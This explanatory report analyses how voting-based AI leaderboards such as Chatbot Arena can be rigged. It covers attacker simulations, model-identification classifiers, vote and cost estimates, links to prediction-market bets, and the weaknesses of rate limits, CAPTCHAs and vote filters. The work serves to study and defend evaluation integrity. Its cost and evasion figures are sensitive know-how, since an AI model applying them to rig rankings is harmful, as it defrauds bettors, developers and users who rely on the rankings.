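*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an attack that does not require owning the target model. The attacker can query any model on the leaderboard, collect its answers, and train a simple classifier on the words each model tends to use. The classifier distinguished the target's answers from other models' with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. A model's owner could probably identify its answers even more accurately, for instance by logging everything it writes.

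The research team included Chatbot Arena's own developers, who supplied the simulation software. Starting from a record of 1,670,250 votes by 477,322 users, the software added an attacker who votes for the target (or against it, to push it down) after recognizing it, and otherwise leaves without voting. The researchers counted the attacker's votes and interactions (all prompts sent) separately:

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
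|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Third down to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The target model appears in only about one battle in 65, so the attacker needs about 65 interactions for each vote. Casting the 696 votes that could put a model in first place would therefore take about 45,000 prompts, or 900 each for 50 people.

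According to the paper's text, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two such moves in its table took more. Pushing the third-place model down to fourth took 3,125 votes, and raising the fourth-place model to third took 1,236. Both moves involve the same third-place model, which already had 77,509 votes, about four times as many as either of its neighbors. A rating based on more votes is harder to shift, so the number of votes needed to move a model one place depends heavily on which models the attacker wants to reorder.

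Models at the bottom took far fewer votes to move. The last-placed model climbed from 129th to 79th with less than half the votes that the fifth-placed model needed to reach first, though hardly anyone would notice a change that low in the rankings.

The vote counts also seem to leave out mistaken votes. The simulation assumes that the classifier raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Very few battles include the target, so an attacker who trusted the classifier would cast about three mistaken votes for every correct one. The published figures show only one vote per 65 interactions, which is too few to include these mistakes, so they presumably count only the correct votes. Mistaken votes would do little to stop the attack, because they would go to many different models and roughly cancel out. When the researchers lowered the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 90%, the 50-place climb took only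 137 more votes. But the attacker would cast about four times as many votes as the table suggests, which might make the attack easier to spot.

### Voting on every battle

The target model appears in fewer than 2% of battles, so an attacker who votes only when it appears makes no use of the rest. Min and colleagues had their attacker vote in every battle, because a vote between two other models can also affect the target's rank. The attacker chooses the outcome that most helps the target. One version of the strategy calculates this from the full record of past votes, and the other uses only the scores on the public leaderboard.

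The researchers used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, setting aside a tenth to stand in for other people's new votes. In the first test the attacker simply knew which models were in each battle. The targets started at an average of 92nd place and gained the following number of places:

| Battles the attacker sees | Voting only for the target | Voting on every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
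| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 21 to 22 |

Min and colleagues then made the attack harder in several ways. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, 20,000 votes raised the target model only four to six places. When the target never appeared, the attacker still raised it five or six places by voting on other models. Adding 100,000 votes from other users barely reduced the gains.

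The method was much less effective near the top of the ranking. In a further test with 22 other targets, voting on every battle gained an average of two places, compared with about one for the simpler method. The models that started third, fourth and fifth each moved by one place at most. High places were also the hardest to gain in the other replay. This matters because an unscrupulous company would probably care most about them.

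In the most realistic test, the attacker had to recognize the models by their answers. The researchers built a smaller leaderboard with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, and trained a classifier that identified the right model about 79% of the time. An attacker with access to the full voting record raised four target models by an average of about five places. With only the public scores, the average gain was about three places. Voting only for the target raised it by one to three places, even when the attacker recognized the models perfectly.

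These gains are smaller than the ten places in the idealized test, but five places on a list of 25 is a fifth of the ranking. This test treats recognition more realistically, but its leaderboard is less realistic because a record of 23,000 votes is much easier to shift than one of 1.7 million. An outsider today would probably gain closer to three places than five, because Arena publishes only some of its votes.

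The researchers also tested their classifier on answers that three models had written on the live site. It correctly identified 22 to 30 of the 30 answers in each batch. These answers didn't come from anonymous battles, but the results suggest that the classifier can also work on text the researchers didn't generate themselves.

### What "hundreds of votes" means

Min and colleagues say in their paper's summary that an attacker can improve a model's rank with "only hundreds of" new votes, but their table of results by number of votes starts at 5,000, so it doesn't establish this. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* provides better support. In its simulations, many one-place moves took between 126 and 903 votes, though each also took between 9,000 and 60,000 interactions.

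The two papers use the word "vote" differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker takes part in, including those where the attacker abstains, and note in a footnote that their votes correspond to the other paper's interactions. In their replay, an attacker who voted only for the target gained five places in 20,000 battles. If all 129 models were equally likely to appear, the target would have been in about 310 of those battles, so the attacker would have cast about 310 actual votes. An attacker who voted in every battle gained the same five places with 5,000 battles and 5,000 actual votes.

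Voting on every battle thus requires a quarter as many battles but about sixteen times as many false votes. This helps an attacker if the site mainly limits how many prompts people can send, but makes detection more likely if the site mainly looks for suspicious votes.

"Hundreds of votes" fairly describes the effort needed to overtake a closely ranked model, if we ignore the battles the attacker has to skip. It is misleading for moving a model from fifth to first, which took thousands of votes and more than 200,000 interactions in the same simulation.

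### What a replay can't show

All three studies assume that the false votes count toward the ranking. On the live site, bot checks, voting limits and later filtering could each remove some of them. Zhao and colleagues got a few automated tie votes past the bot checks, but an inspection might catch thousands of votes for one model. The simulations also leave out any reaction from the site's operator, who could notice a model's sudden rise, look at who voted for it, and delete their votes.

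The studies could also overestimate how many interactions an attack takes. The two larger replays mostly treat every model as equally likely to appear, while the live site favors new ones. If a model appeared in one battle in five, as each version of Yi-Lightning did that October, its developer could cast 696 votes in about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000. A new model also has few votes, so each additional vote affects its rating more. The most dangerous attacker is therefore probably a company promoting a model it has just submitted, but none of the three studies simulated that case directly.

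Replaying the old votes also requires assuming they were honest. If someone had already rigged some of them, the researchers would have taken the rigged ranking as the true one. Since these tests, the leaderboard has also grown to more than five times as many votes and more than three times as many models, and it now weights battles differently, so the 2025 figures don't show what an attack would require today.

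### Replays from 2026

Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, repeated the target-only attack with about 140,000 battles from a dataset released in July 2025. Moving a model from fifth to first took 1,618 votes and 45,800 interactions, far fewer than the 206,000 interactions in the earlier replay. This is probably because this record was shorter and had fewer models, so the target appeared in about one battle in 28.

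Cho and Kim then let the attacker also vote against the three models that started at the top. The same climb took fewer interactions (22,200) but more votes (3,066), the same trade-off as when an attacker votes on every battle. Moving from fifth to fourth place took 53 votes and 500 interactions. The researchers caution that these are relative figures from a simulation, not estimates of what an attack on the live site would require.

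The researchers trained a small language model to recognize the target model's answers more accurately than simple word counts could. It made little difference for the fifth-placed model, which an attacker using word counts could move to first with about as few interactions. For a model in 45th place, the better detector cut the interactions needed to reach first from about 85,000 to 64,700. Hiding the models' identities a little better would probably not stop an attacker whose model is already near the top.

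Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the most damaging votes to add. They used the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes in which Huang and colleagues had changed first place by deleting two, and found that adding nine well-chosen votes also changed it. Nine were enough even when every added vote went to the model in the pair that already had the higher score. Such votes would look ordinary, which makes them hard to detect by searching for surprising results.

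But a real attacker can't choose the pairings, so the researchers also tested an attacker who had to take pairs in the order they came. This attacker needed an average of 74 votes to move a model in or out of a chosen group at the top, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method. These averages include basketball and tennis rankings, and each run stopped after 120 pairs, so they are weak evidence of how many votes the harder moves on a large chatbot leaderboard would take.

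Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated vote rigging for nearly every model in a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes moved models up by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, because a small rise in score carried them past several others. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows which models are in each battle. In their tests, identifying models worked well for open models but much less well for closed ones.

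Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If moving a model two or three places still took 2% of the votes, an attacker would need about 185,000 false votes on today's text leaderboard. That estimate assumes that each model's number of battles grows along with the total. A new model with only a few thousand battles would still take far fewer false votes to move.

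They also simulated an attack in which the attacker votes honestly but asks questions only in areas where the target model is unusually strong. Adding battles in Hungarian, for example, raised one model from 33rd to 18th. Because the votes are honest, this doesn't meet the definition of coordinated manipulation, but it can distort the ranking just as badly. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers added copies of existing battles and accepted languages with as few as 20 of them. If a model had won a few Hungarian battles by luck, copying them would repeat those wins, whereas the model might well lose on new questions.

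In a contest between two models, reversing a vote changes the lead by twice as much as adding one. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) gives a rule under which a lead of 100 wins can withstand at most 49 reversed votes. The paper also replays real Arena votes to test how rigging affects statistical claims about which model is better. Rigged votes could make standard methods certify a false order. Methods designed to tolerate a stated number of false votes remained reliable as long as the attacker did not exceed that number.

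### Images, video and agents

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also examined Vision Arena (questions about images) and WebDev Arena (web pages). On both, they failed to change first place by adding votes equal to 5% of the total. Lower ranks were as easy to change as those on the text leaderboard. Five added votes changed which models made the top 14 on Vision Arena, and six changed the top 12 on WebDev Arena. When the researchers required the new order to be statistically clear, they could not produce one on either leaderboard by adding votes.

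Leaderboards for image generators may be more exposed, because the models are easier to recognize. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated images with 22 models from 280 prompts collected from a public leaderboard. By comparing a new image with examples from each model, they identified its source 91% of the time. When they only had to decide whether one particular model had made the image, they were right 99% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to choose the prompt, which most of these sites don't let visitors do.

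Recognizing which model produced an output costs more for images than for text. Generating five example images with each model for a single prompt costs about $5.40 and gives roughly 85% accuracy. Naseh and colleagues call this cost negligible for a large organization, but they didn't simulate any votes, and an attacker may have to see thousands of battles. At that price, the 45,000 interactions that took a text model from second to first would cost about $240,000, or less if prompts recurred. A company promoting its own model could save money by generating examples with that model alone. One version of this cheaper test missed 35% of the model's own images and wrongly attributed 6% of other models' images to it.

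No comparable simulation appears to exist for leaderboards of video generators or AI agents. Video models may well have a recognizable style, since image models do. An agent also leaves more evidence of its identity than a chatbot, such as the order of its actions. But generating a video or completing an agent task usually takes longer than writing a chat reply, so an attacker who had to wait for the right model to appear would get through far fewer battles in a day.

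## Claims of real vote rigging and the money riding on the rankings

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* includes a January 2025 note in which Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. Two months later, a Reddit user claimed to have manipulated the leaderboard for money.

### The Reddit claim

The user said they had written a script to vote on the site and had bet on the result in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. One commenter who read the post put the profit at $10,000, and another put it at $15,000 from two markets. The user also argued that others must be doing the same, especially companies like Google. An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, replied that the company "100%" doesn't, because it would defeat the purpose of the site.

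The post is gone, and readers of the thread said Reddit removed it at the platform's request. The platform replied that its protections would have stopped such votes and that a Python script would not be enough to get past them. It added that attackers might not notice when the site filtered out their votes, and promised to release a test showing that this kind of attack fails.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that the platform never said it had blocked this attack. The poster had described the method in enough detail for the platform to find the votes, so it could have said it had been discarding them all along. Gwern added that when an organization answers a reported hack by listing its defenses and asking for the claim to be deleted, the hack has usually worked.

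Gwern's objection is a good reason to distrust the reply, but it is weak evidence that the votes counted. Operators who silently discard bad votes have an honest reason to be vague, because they want attackers to stay unsure which votes got through. However, the poster had already published the method, so saying plainly that the votes had been filtered out would have revealed very little.

Both the claim and the platform's denial therefore remain unconfirmed. Only the platform can see the votes. The poster could have proved the winnings by naming the trading account, at least on Polymarket, a prediction market whose trades are public. But the winnings wouldn't prove that the votes were rigged, because someone who simply bet on the right company would also have made money.

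The platform could settle the matter by searching its logs for votes from linked accounts or internet addresses that followed the poster's method and kept favoring one company. If it found none, the poster probably invented the story. Otherwise, it could check whether its software had excluded those votes before calculating the scores and, if not, recalculate the ranking without them to see whether a different company would have led when the bets were settled. It could publish the number of these votes and both rankings without identifying any voters.

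### Bets that settle at a fixed hour

The two main venues for these bets are Polymarket and Kalshi. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. The AI contracts are usually bets that a certain company or model will lead Arena's text leaderboard at a stated time. *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31*, a page on Struct, which republishes Polymarket data, gives the rules for a contract from the month of the Reddit post. The company with the highest score at noon Eastern time on March 31, 2025, would win.

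Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the rules for a similar contract, bases the outcome on the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and disregards later revisions. Kalshi settles by the following day unless it opens a review. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) offers a weekly version that usually pays within an hour. A false lead therefore has to last only until the leaderboard is checked. If Arena found and deleted the rigged votes the next morning, the bettor would normally still keep the money.

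The sums are large enough to interest a small group. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) reports the amount traded on Kalshi's market for the best AI at the end of 2025, and the betting site DeFi Rate adds up the Kalshi and Polymarket markets for November 2026. The Polymarket figures come from Struct.

| Bet | Venue | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|
| Google leads on March 31, 2025 | Polymarket | $936,000 |
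| Meta leads on September 30, 2025 | Polymarket | $135,000 |
| Best AI at the end of 2025 (by August 28) | Kalshi | $8.1 million |
| One Claude model leads on June 13, 2026 | Polymarket | $141,000 |
| Anthropic leads at the end of June 2026 (before settlement) | Polymarket | $1.97 million |
| All November 2026 markets on the top model | Both | About $1.95 million |

*Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put trading across all AI prediction markets at around $20 million for August 2025, though not all of those bets depended on Arena. Trading volume overstates what a manipulator could win, because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it.

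The tie-break rules can let a small difference in score decide a bet. Kalshi first compares the best place each model could hold given the confidence intervals, which should protect against tiny differences. But when the leaders are close, several models can share first place on that measure, and Kalshi then picks the one with the highest raw score. Polymarket's 2026 contracts break ties with the unrounded score, according to Struct's *Best AI model on June 20*, so a lead too small to appear on the public page could decide who gets paid.

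One older contract had a different weakness. According to Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every bet on a winner would lose if two models tied for first place on the confidence-interval measure. Read literally, this means that someone betting against the leader could have won by bringing the second model close enough for a statistical tie, which generally takes fewer votes than overtaking the leader.

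Some bets concern a new model's first score, when it still has few votes. In June 2026, people could bet on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with at least 1,530 points, or at least 1,540. According to Struct, about $120,000 was traded on the first threshold and $189,000 on the second. Traders ended up almost certain that the model had passed the first and missed the second, so its score was evidently within 10 points of both. About 30 extra wins would raise the score of a model with the minimum 1,000 votes by 10 points, though a new model may have many more votes by the time Arena lists it.

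### When rigging would pay

The security company Castle points out that manipulation can be profitable without guaranteeing a result. In its example, a campaign raises the chance of winning from 20% to 70%. Suppose someone buys 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each, for $10,000. Without manipulation, the expected payout is also $10,000, so the bet makes nothing on average. With the campaign, the expected payout rises to $35,000, for an expected profit of $25,000 before the campaign's cost.

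In the largest simulation, moving a model from second to first took about 45,000 prompts. The campaign would break even if each prompt cost about 55 cents, including accounts, hardware and the risk of getting caught. A script could run for far less than that on an undefended site, but Arena has protections, and nobody outside Arena knows how much they add to the cost.

The market also has to be big enough, because an order for 50,000 contracts would push up the price in a small one. When Struct recorded the market for June 20, 2026, its trading volume was only $8,000. Kalshi sets an accountability level of $25,000 per trader on each outcome. Exchanges typically use such a level to decide which traders to question, so it may discourage large bets without forbidding them. A group could also split its bets among several people.

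The trading rules don't seem to have been written to address voters. Robinhood's weekly contract bars employees of the ranking's publisher and anyone with important non-public information about the ranking from trading. Someone who has secretly cast thousands of false votes arguably has such information, but the rule doesn't mention influencing the result. The exchange would also have to find out about the votes before it could enforce the rule.

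People can also profit from AI bets without manipulating a ranking. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. If the bettors were insiders, they profited from advance knowledge without manipulating a feedback channel. Someone who knew that a strong model was about to appear could profit from an Arena contract in the same way, so suspicious bets alone are poor evidence of rigged votes.

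### A false number one on Spotify

The music charts are the closest parallel outside AI. In late June 2026, plays of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose 70% overnight, taking it to the top of Spotify's daily US chart, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026). Spotify then removed streams it didn't believe came from genuine listeners.

Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams, and the song fell to fourth. But Kalshi had already used the inflated figures to settle a market on June's top song, with about $3 million in trading, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* (2026) reports. The song had been in the top five for weeks, so whoever bought the streams only had to move it up a few places. Castle says traders had put its chance of reaching number one at roughly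 2.5%, so a winning bet would have been very profitable.

Caleb Davies, a trader who follows the charts closely, spotted the jump and called it a 1-in-77-octillion event. That isn't a realistic probability, because it seems to assume that daily changes follow a bell curve, and songs do sometimes go viral. Spotify removed the streams, which is much better evidence that they were false.

The false streams are documented, but it is still unknown who paid for them. Gil (2026) notes in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* that Spotify did not confirm a link to the betting and that there is no definitive evidence that Kalshi traders were responsible. Kalshi said it was investigating. Nothing suggests that Todd or his team took part. Similarly, a company whose model suddenly climbed on Arena might have nothing to do with the votes and might not know that people were betting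 on it.

Rigging Arena this way would be harder. Anyone can play a chosen song over and over, but a voter on Arena has to wait for the right model to appear and then recognize it. Arena has the same timing problem as Spotify, which found the false streams within days but still corrected the chart too late to affect the payout.

### Arena's income from the companies it ranks

AI companies and Arena itself probably have more money at stake in the rankings than bettors do. The companies use a high rank in their publicity, and investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement from Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal.

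Much of that value comes from a service Arena introduced in September 2025, which sells AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its voters. The Next Web (2026) reports that the service's annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay based on usage.

Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. This gives it a strong reason to prevent rigging, since nobody would pay much for data from a leaderboard they thought was fake. It also gives Arena a reason to keep quiet about a successful attack and to avoid offending labs that run many tests. None of these figures is evidence that paying customers get better ranks. But Arena has a lot of money at stake when it vouches for its own integrity, which is another reason to want to see the logs behind its reply to the Reddit claim.

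### Raising a rank with honest votes

A company may be able to improve its rank without false votes. In April 2025, researchers from the AI company Cohere, Stanford, MIT and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which accused Arena of letting a few large companies test many unreleased models in private and publish only the scores they liked. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the months before it released Llama 4. Arena accepted some of the criticism but disputed several of the numbers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

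This practice can inflate a score because every score depends partly on luck. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants and each gets 3,000 votes against opponents of the same strength. Chance would typically move each score about 6 points up or down, and the luckiest of the 27 would score about 13 points too high on average. The company could publish that score and withdraw the other variants, so its published score would be inflated even if every voter voted honestly.

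Arena replied that the paper greatly exaggerated this effect. The paper had suggested a gain of 100 points or more, but Arena pointed out that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

Arena seems to be right about the size of the effect, and its figure is close to the rough calculation above. But 11 points is still enough to matter at the top of the leaderboard, where the first two models were 7 points apart in November 2026. Arena is also right that the effect fades. If a model starts with 3,000 votes that put it 11 points too high and then gets 27,000 new ones, the error falls to about 1 point. However, a company announces its rank at launch, when the error is largest, and a bet may settle that week.

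Arena also said it would label a model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and would keep the label until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 earlier votes still counted, the score would be 6 to 7 points too high when the label came off. The label is better than no warning, but a higher threshold would make more sense when scores are close.

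The two sides also disagreed about an experiment in which the researchers submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,054. Arena answered that the difference was ordinary noise, because the margins of error, around 20 points or more each way, overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit that noise by submitting many versions and keeping the highest score.

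Arena defended its policy as fair, saying that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs like OpenAI or xAI. The comparison leaves out Meta, which had 27. Cohere wasn't a neutral critic either. Willison calls the study "quite a salty paper" and quotes its disclosure that some of the researchers had submitted models to the leaderboard. This gave them a motive to complain, but also firsthand knowledge of how the testing worked.

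The researchers' other main complaint was that companies whose models appear in more battles can collect more of the public's prompts and votes, and can use them to train models that do well on Arena in particular. They reported that training on Arena data improved a model's performance by 112%. Arena objected that they had measured this on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, and not on the live site. The figure therefore can't predict a model's rank, but it is still relevant because Arena-Hard is supposed to track Arena closely.

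Luck is only part of the problem with private testing. If the 27 variants really differ, the company can learn which one voters like best and release it. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But Willison notes that voters tend to favor bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, which may have little to do with a model's quality. A company that keeps picking the variant with the most popular formatting will rise in the ranking, and new votes won't bring it down, because new voters like the same formatting.

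With Llama 4, Meta also customized one version for voters and released a different one to the public. Collecting more votes would only have made the customized version's score more precise.

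## Defenses and what they cost

Arena labels privately tested models to warn readers that their scores may be too high, but the label does nothing about false votes. Operators can defend a feedback channel against false inputs by making each one harder to submit, detecting the campaign that sends them, or limiting what they can change. Nearly all of these defenses also burden honest users in some way.

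### Making each false vote more expensive

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for what an attacker would have to spend:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + one-time cost of learning to recognize the models

The number of accounts needed is the number of actions (prompts or votes) divided by the maximum number of actions per account, rounded up.

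The one-time cost was at most $440. The researchers used 200 prompts and estimated that, for each prompt, collecting 50 answers from each of 30 models cost no more than $2.20. On a site with no defenses, an attacker would need only one account and each action would cost almost nothing, so $440 would be nearly the whole cost. A site can't do much about the one-time cost, but it can raise the cost of each account and each action.

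In the paper's simulation, moving a model from second to first place took about 45,000 prompts. The table shows what those prompts might cost under different defenses, assuming for illustration that an account costs $5.

| Defense | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| 100 prompts per account, at $5 an account | 450 | $2,690 |
| 10 prompts per account, at $5 an account | 4,500 | $22,940 |
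| Every prompt must be new | 1 | $99,000 |

In the last row, the site ignores votes on any prompt that somebody has used before. The attacker has to collect new answers for every prompt, paying $2.20 each time instead of $440 once. A bettor who expected to make $25,000 from a rigged ranking would lose money on a $99,000 campaign, but a company might still think first place was worth that price.

But the $99,000 estimate is probably far too high. Min and colleagues trained one classifier on thousands of prompts and found that it could recognize models from their answers to prompts it had never seen. On answers from the live site, it identified the model correctly 161 times out of 180 for new prompts and 167 times out of 180 for prompts from its training. An attacker with a classifier like this would pay for the training answers only once. They would cost less than $300 at the prices in the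 other paper, and new prompts would add very little to that. The classifier would presumably make more mistakes on Arena's full list of models than on the 25 it learned to tell apart.

The attack also costs much less for a model that appears often. If a newly released model took part in one battle in five, its developer would need only about 3,500 prompts, which would cost $7,700 even at $2.20 each. The developer could also recognize its own model's answers without buying answers from other models. A rule requiring new prompts is therefore least effective against such a developer, who has the most to gain. The rule also discards honest votes, because many people ask the same questions.

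According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the most effective way to raise the price of an account is to require voters to sign in with an email address, phone number or social media profile. Most honest voters already have one, but an attacker may need hundreds. The paper also notes that voters may use the site differently once they lose their anonymity. Some might stop asking about an illness or a legal problem, and people who dislike signing up might leave, so the ranking would reflect different voters and different questions. The paper doesn't measure how large this change would be.

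Limits on each account work only if they are low enough to inconvenience an attacker. The paper suggests basing them on ordinary use, for example on the median. That seems too strict, since about half of honest users would run into the limit. A higher limit mainly slows a campaign down. At 20 prompts a day per account, sending 45,000 prompts would take 75 accounts running for a month, or about 320 running for a week. This could matter a lot to someone betting on next week's ranking, but much less to a company that can start months ahead.

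A site can also ask voters to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, before every prompt or vote. Attackers can pay services to solve the puzzles automatically. If a service charged one cent per puzzle, solving 45,000 would cost only $450. Honest voters would have to spend time solving the puzzles, and some would probably give up.

### Detecting a campaign

An operator can also look for users with unusual voting patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a test that uses past votes to estimate how often ordinary voters choose each model. The test calculates how improbable each user's series of votes would be for an ordinary voter. It repeats the calculation for many simulated honest users, and flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a series at least as improbable.

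The test caught attackers who voted for their target whenever it appeared and chose at random in other battles. Attackers who imitate ordinary voters are harder to catch.

The test also flags about 1% of honest users by design. If the site had applied it to all 477,322 people in the paper's voting record, it would have wrongly flagged about 4,800. That estimate assumes that honest people differ only by chance, which is clearly untrue. Someone who always writes in Hungarian may have good reasons to prefer a model that most voters don't. Extra Hungarian battles strongly favored one model in the simulation by Fleisig and colleagues, so a group of honest Hungarian speakers could look a lot like a campaign for that model. Discarding their votes would make the ranking less useful to other Hungarian speakers. The operator could compare them only with people who write in the same language, but would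 then have far fewer votes to show what is normal.

The paper proposes publishing slightly inaccurate scores to expose attackers who imitate honest voters. An attacker who copies the published ranking would reproduce its errors, while honest voters wouldn't because they judge the answers themselves. In the paper's tests, larger errors made attackers easier to catch but also changed the public ranking more.

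This would be a serious drawback on a leaderboard as close as Arena's. If Arena had added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score in November 2026, the second-placed model, 7 points behind, would have appeared ahead of the first about 16% of the time, so the errors could have decided who won a bet. Adding errors would also conflict with Arena's stated policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard using its public code and data, because an honest audit would no longer reproduce the published scores.

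Min and colleagues tried a simpler rule against attackers who vote only when their target appears. If a user makes the same choice, such as abstaining, 100 times in a row, the site discards their next 200 votes. This cut the attackers' gain in rank by 80%. With 129 models on the list, the target has about a one-in-five chance of not appearing in any given 100 battles, so an attacker who always abstains when it doesn't appear soon triggers the rule. Few honest voters would be affected. People who use the site as a free chatbot and never vote would trigger the rule constantly, but they cast no votes for the site to discard. The rule works only against attackers who are this repetitive.

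The two papers test detection one user at a time, so neither shows how well an operator could find a group whose members each cast a few false votes. An operator might do better by looking at accounts together, for instance those that signed up on the same day and favor the same model. But honest fans who arrive together after a product launch would produce a similar pattern. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes that stopping a rich attacker altogether is almost impossible, since one could hire large numbers of people to vote, and aims instead to make an attack more expensive.

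### Throwing out unlikely votes

An operator who can't identify the attackers can still discard suspicious votes. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, based on the models' existing scores, was above a set threshold. The table shows how many places an attacker's model still gained on average.

| Discard a loss if the favorite's chance was above | Voting only for the target | Voting on every battle, with the full record | Voting on every battle, with public scores only |
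|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Even at the filter's strictest setting, attackers who voted on every battle could still move a model six or seven places. The filter is weakest among the leading models, where rankings matter most, because their scores are so similar that neither result of a battle between them would look unlikely enough to discard.

The filter mostly harms weak models. Honest voters would be expected to prefer the small model Granite 4.1 8B to Gemini 4 Carbon in about 22% of their battles. At the 70% setting, the filter would discard all of those votes and keep all of Gemini's wins, so Granite's score would drop even if nobody had cheated. A model whose early score was too low would have a similar problem, since the filter would discard the surprising wins against strong models that could correct the score.

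Filtering can also change the top of a ranking by accident. Huang and colleagues changed first place by deleting two votes, both upsets of the kind this filter targets. An operator who discards votes automatically should therefore check whether the filter changes the order at the top, and disclose it if it does.

### Limiting what false votes can change

Some defenses reduce the effect of the few false votes that get through. The simplest is to wait for more votes before publishing a score. If Arena raised its minimum from 1,000 votes to 10,000, lifting a new model's score by 7 points would take about 206 extra wins instead of 21. Readers would have to wait longer for new models' scores, and developers would also dislike the delay because they want a rank to announce at launch.

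Arena shows new models more often, which gives them reliable scores sooner but also helps a developer who wants to rig the votes. Its policy allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity," so Arena could withhold the extra battles from a model whose votes look suspicious. Arena doesn't say in the policy whether it does this.

An operator can also limit which votes count. TTS Arena, a site where people compare computer-generated voices, counts only votes on random prompts that nobody has used before. Visitors may type their own text, but votes on it don't affect the ranking, so attackers can't influence the ranking with prompts that make their target easy to recognize. The drawback is that the ranking shows how well the voices read the site's sentences, which may differ from what people want read aloud.

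Arena changed its video leaderboards in a similar way. People on its Discord server could once vote on videos that others had requested, so one pair of videos could receive several votes. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote. A group of friends can no longer all vote the same way on one pair, although each of them can still request their own.

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that also uses signals from people's behavior, such as whether they download the resulting file, ask the agent to try again or express disapproval. Faking these signals would probably take longer than clicking a button, because the attacker has to go through a whole task, but an attacker could automate that too. The signals are also ambiguous, since an honest user might download a file just to see what is wrong with it.

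### Protecting ratings and conversations

The cost formula gives a less reassuring result for chatbot ratings. People using ChatGPT know which company's product they are rating, so an attacker doesn't have to pay to identify the model or go through thousands of battles waiting for it to appear. In the earlier example of a disputed election, the group's 1,500 ratings would take 300 accounts at five ratings each, costing $1,500 at $5 an account. The group's main difficulty is that it can't tell whether the company used the ratings.

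Delaying updates makes manipulation harder, but it also delays the response to honest complaints. If users report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the company shouldn't wait until the next training run to fix it. It needs a faster route, such as having staff check the reports and change the chatbot's instructions, but people could then try to manipulate that route instead.

Developers can also cap how much any one account counts. Without a cap, the group supplies 52% of the ratings on the election. If the 1,400 ordinary ratings came from 1,000 people and the developer counts only one rating per person on each topic, the group's share falls to 23%. Someone who buys 1,500 accounts can get around the cap, though it makes the campaign more expensive. The cap also discards some information from honest people who rate many answers carefully, and it works only if the developer can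 tell which ratings came from the same account.

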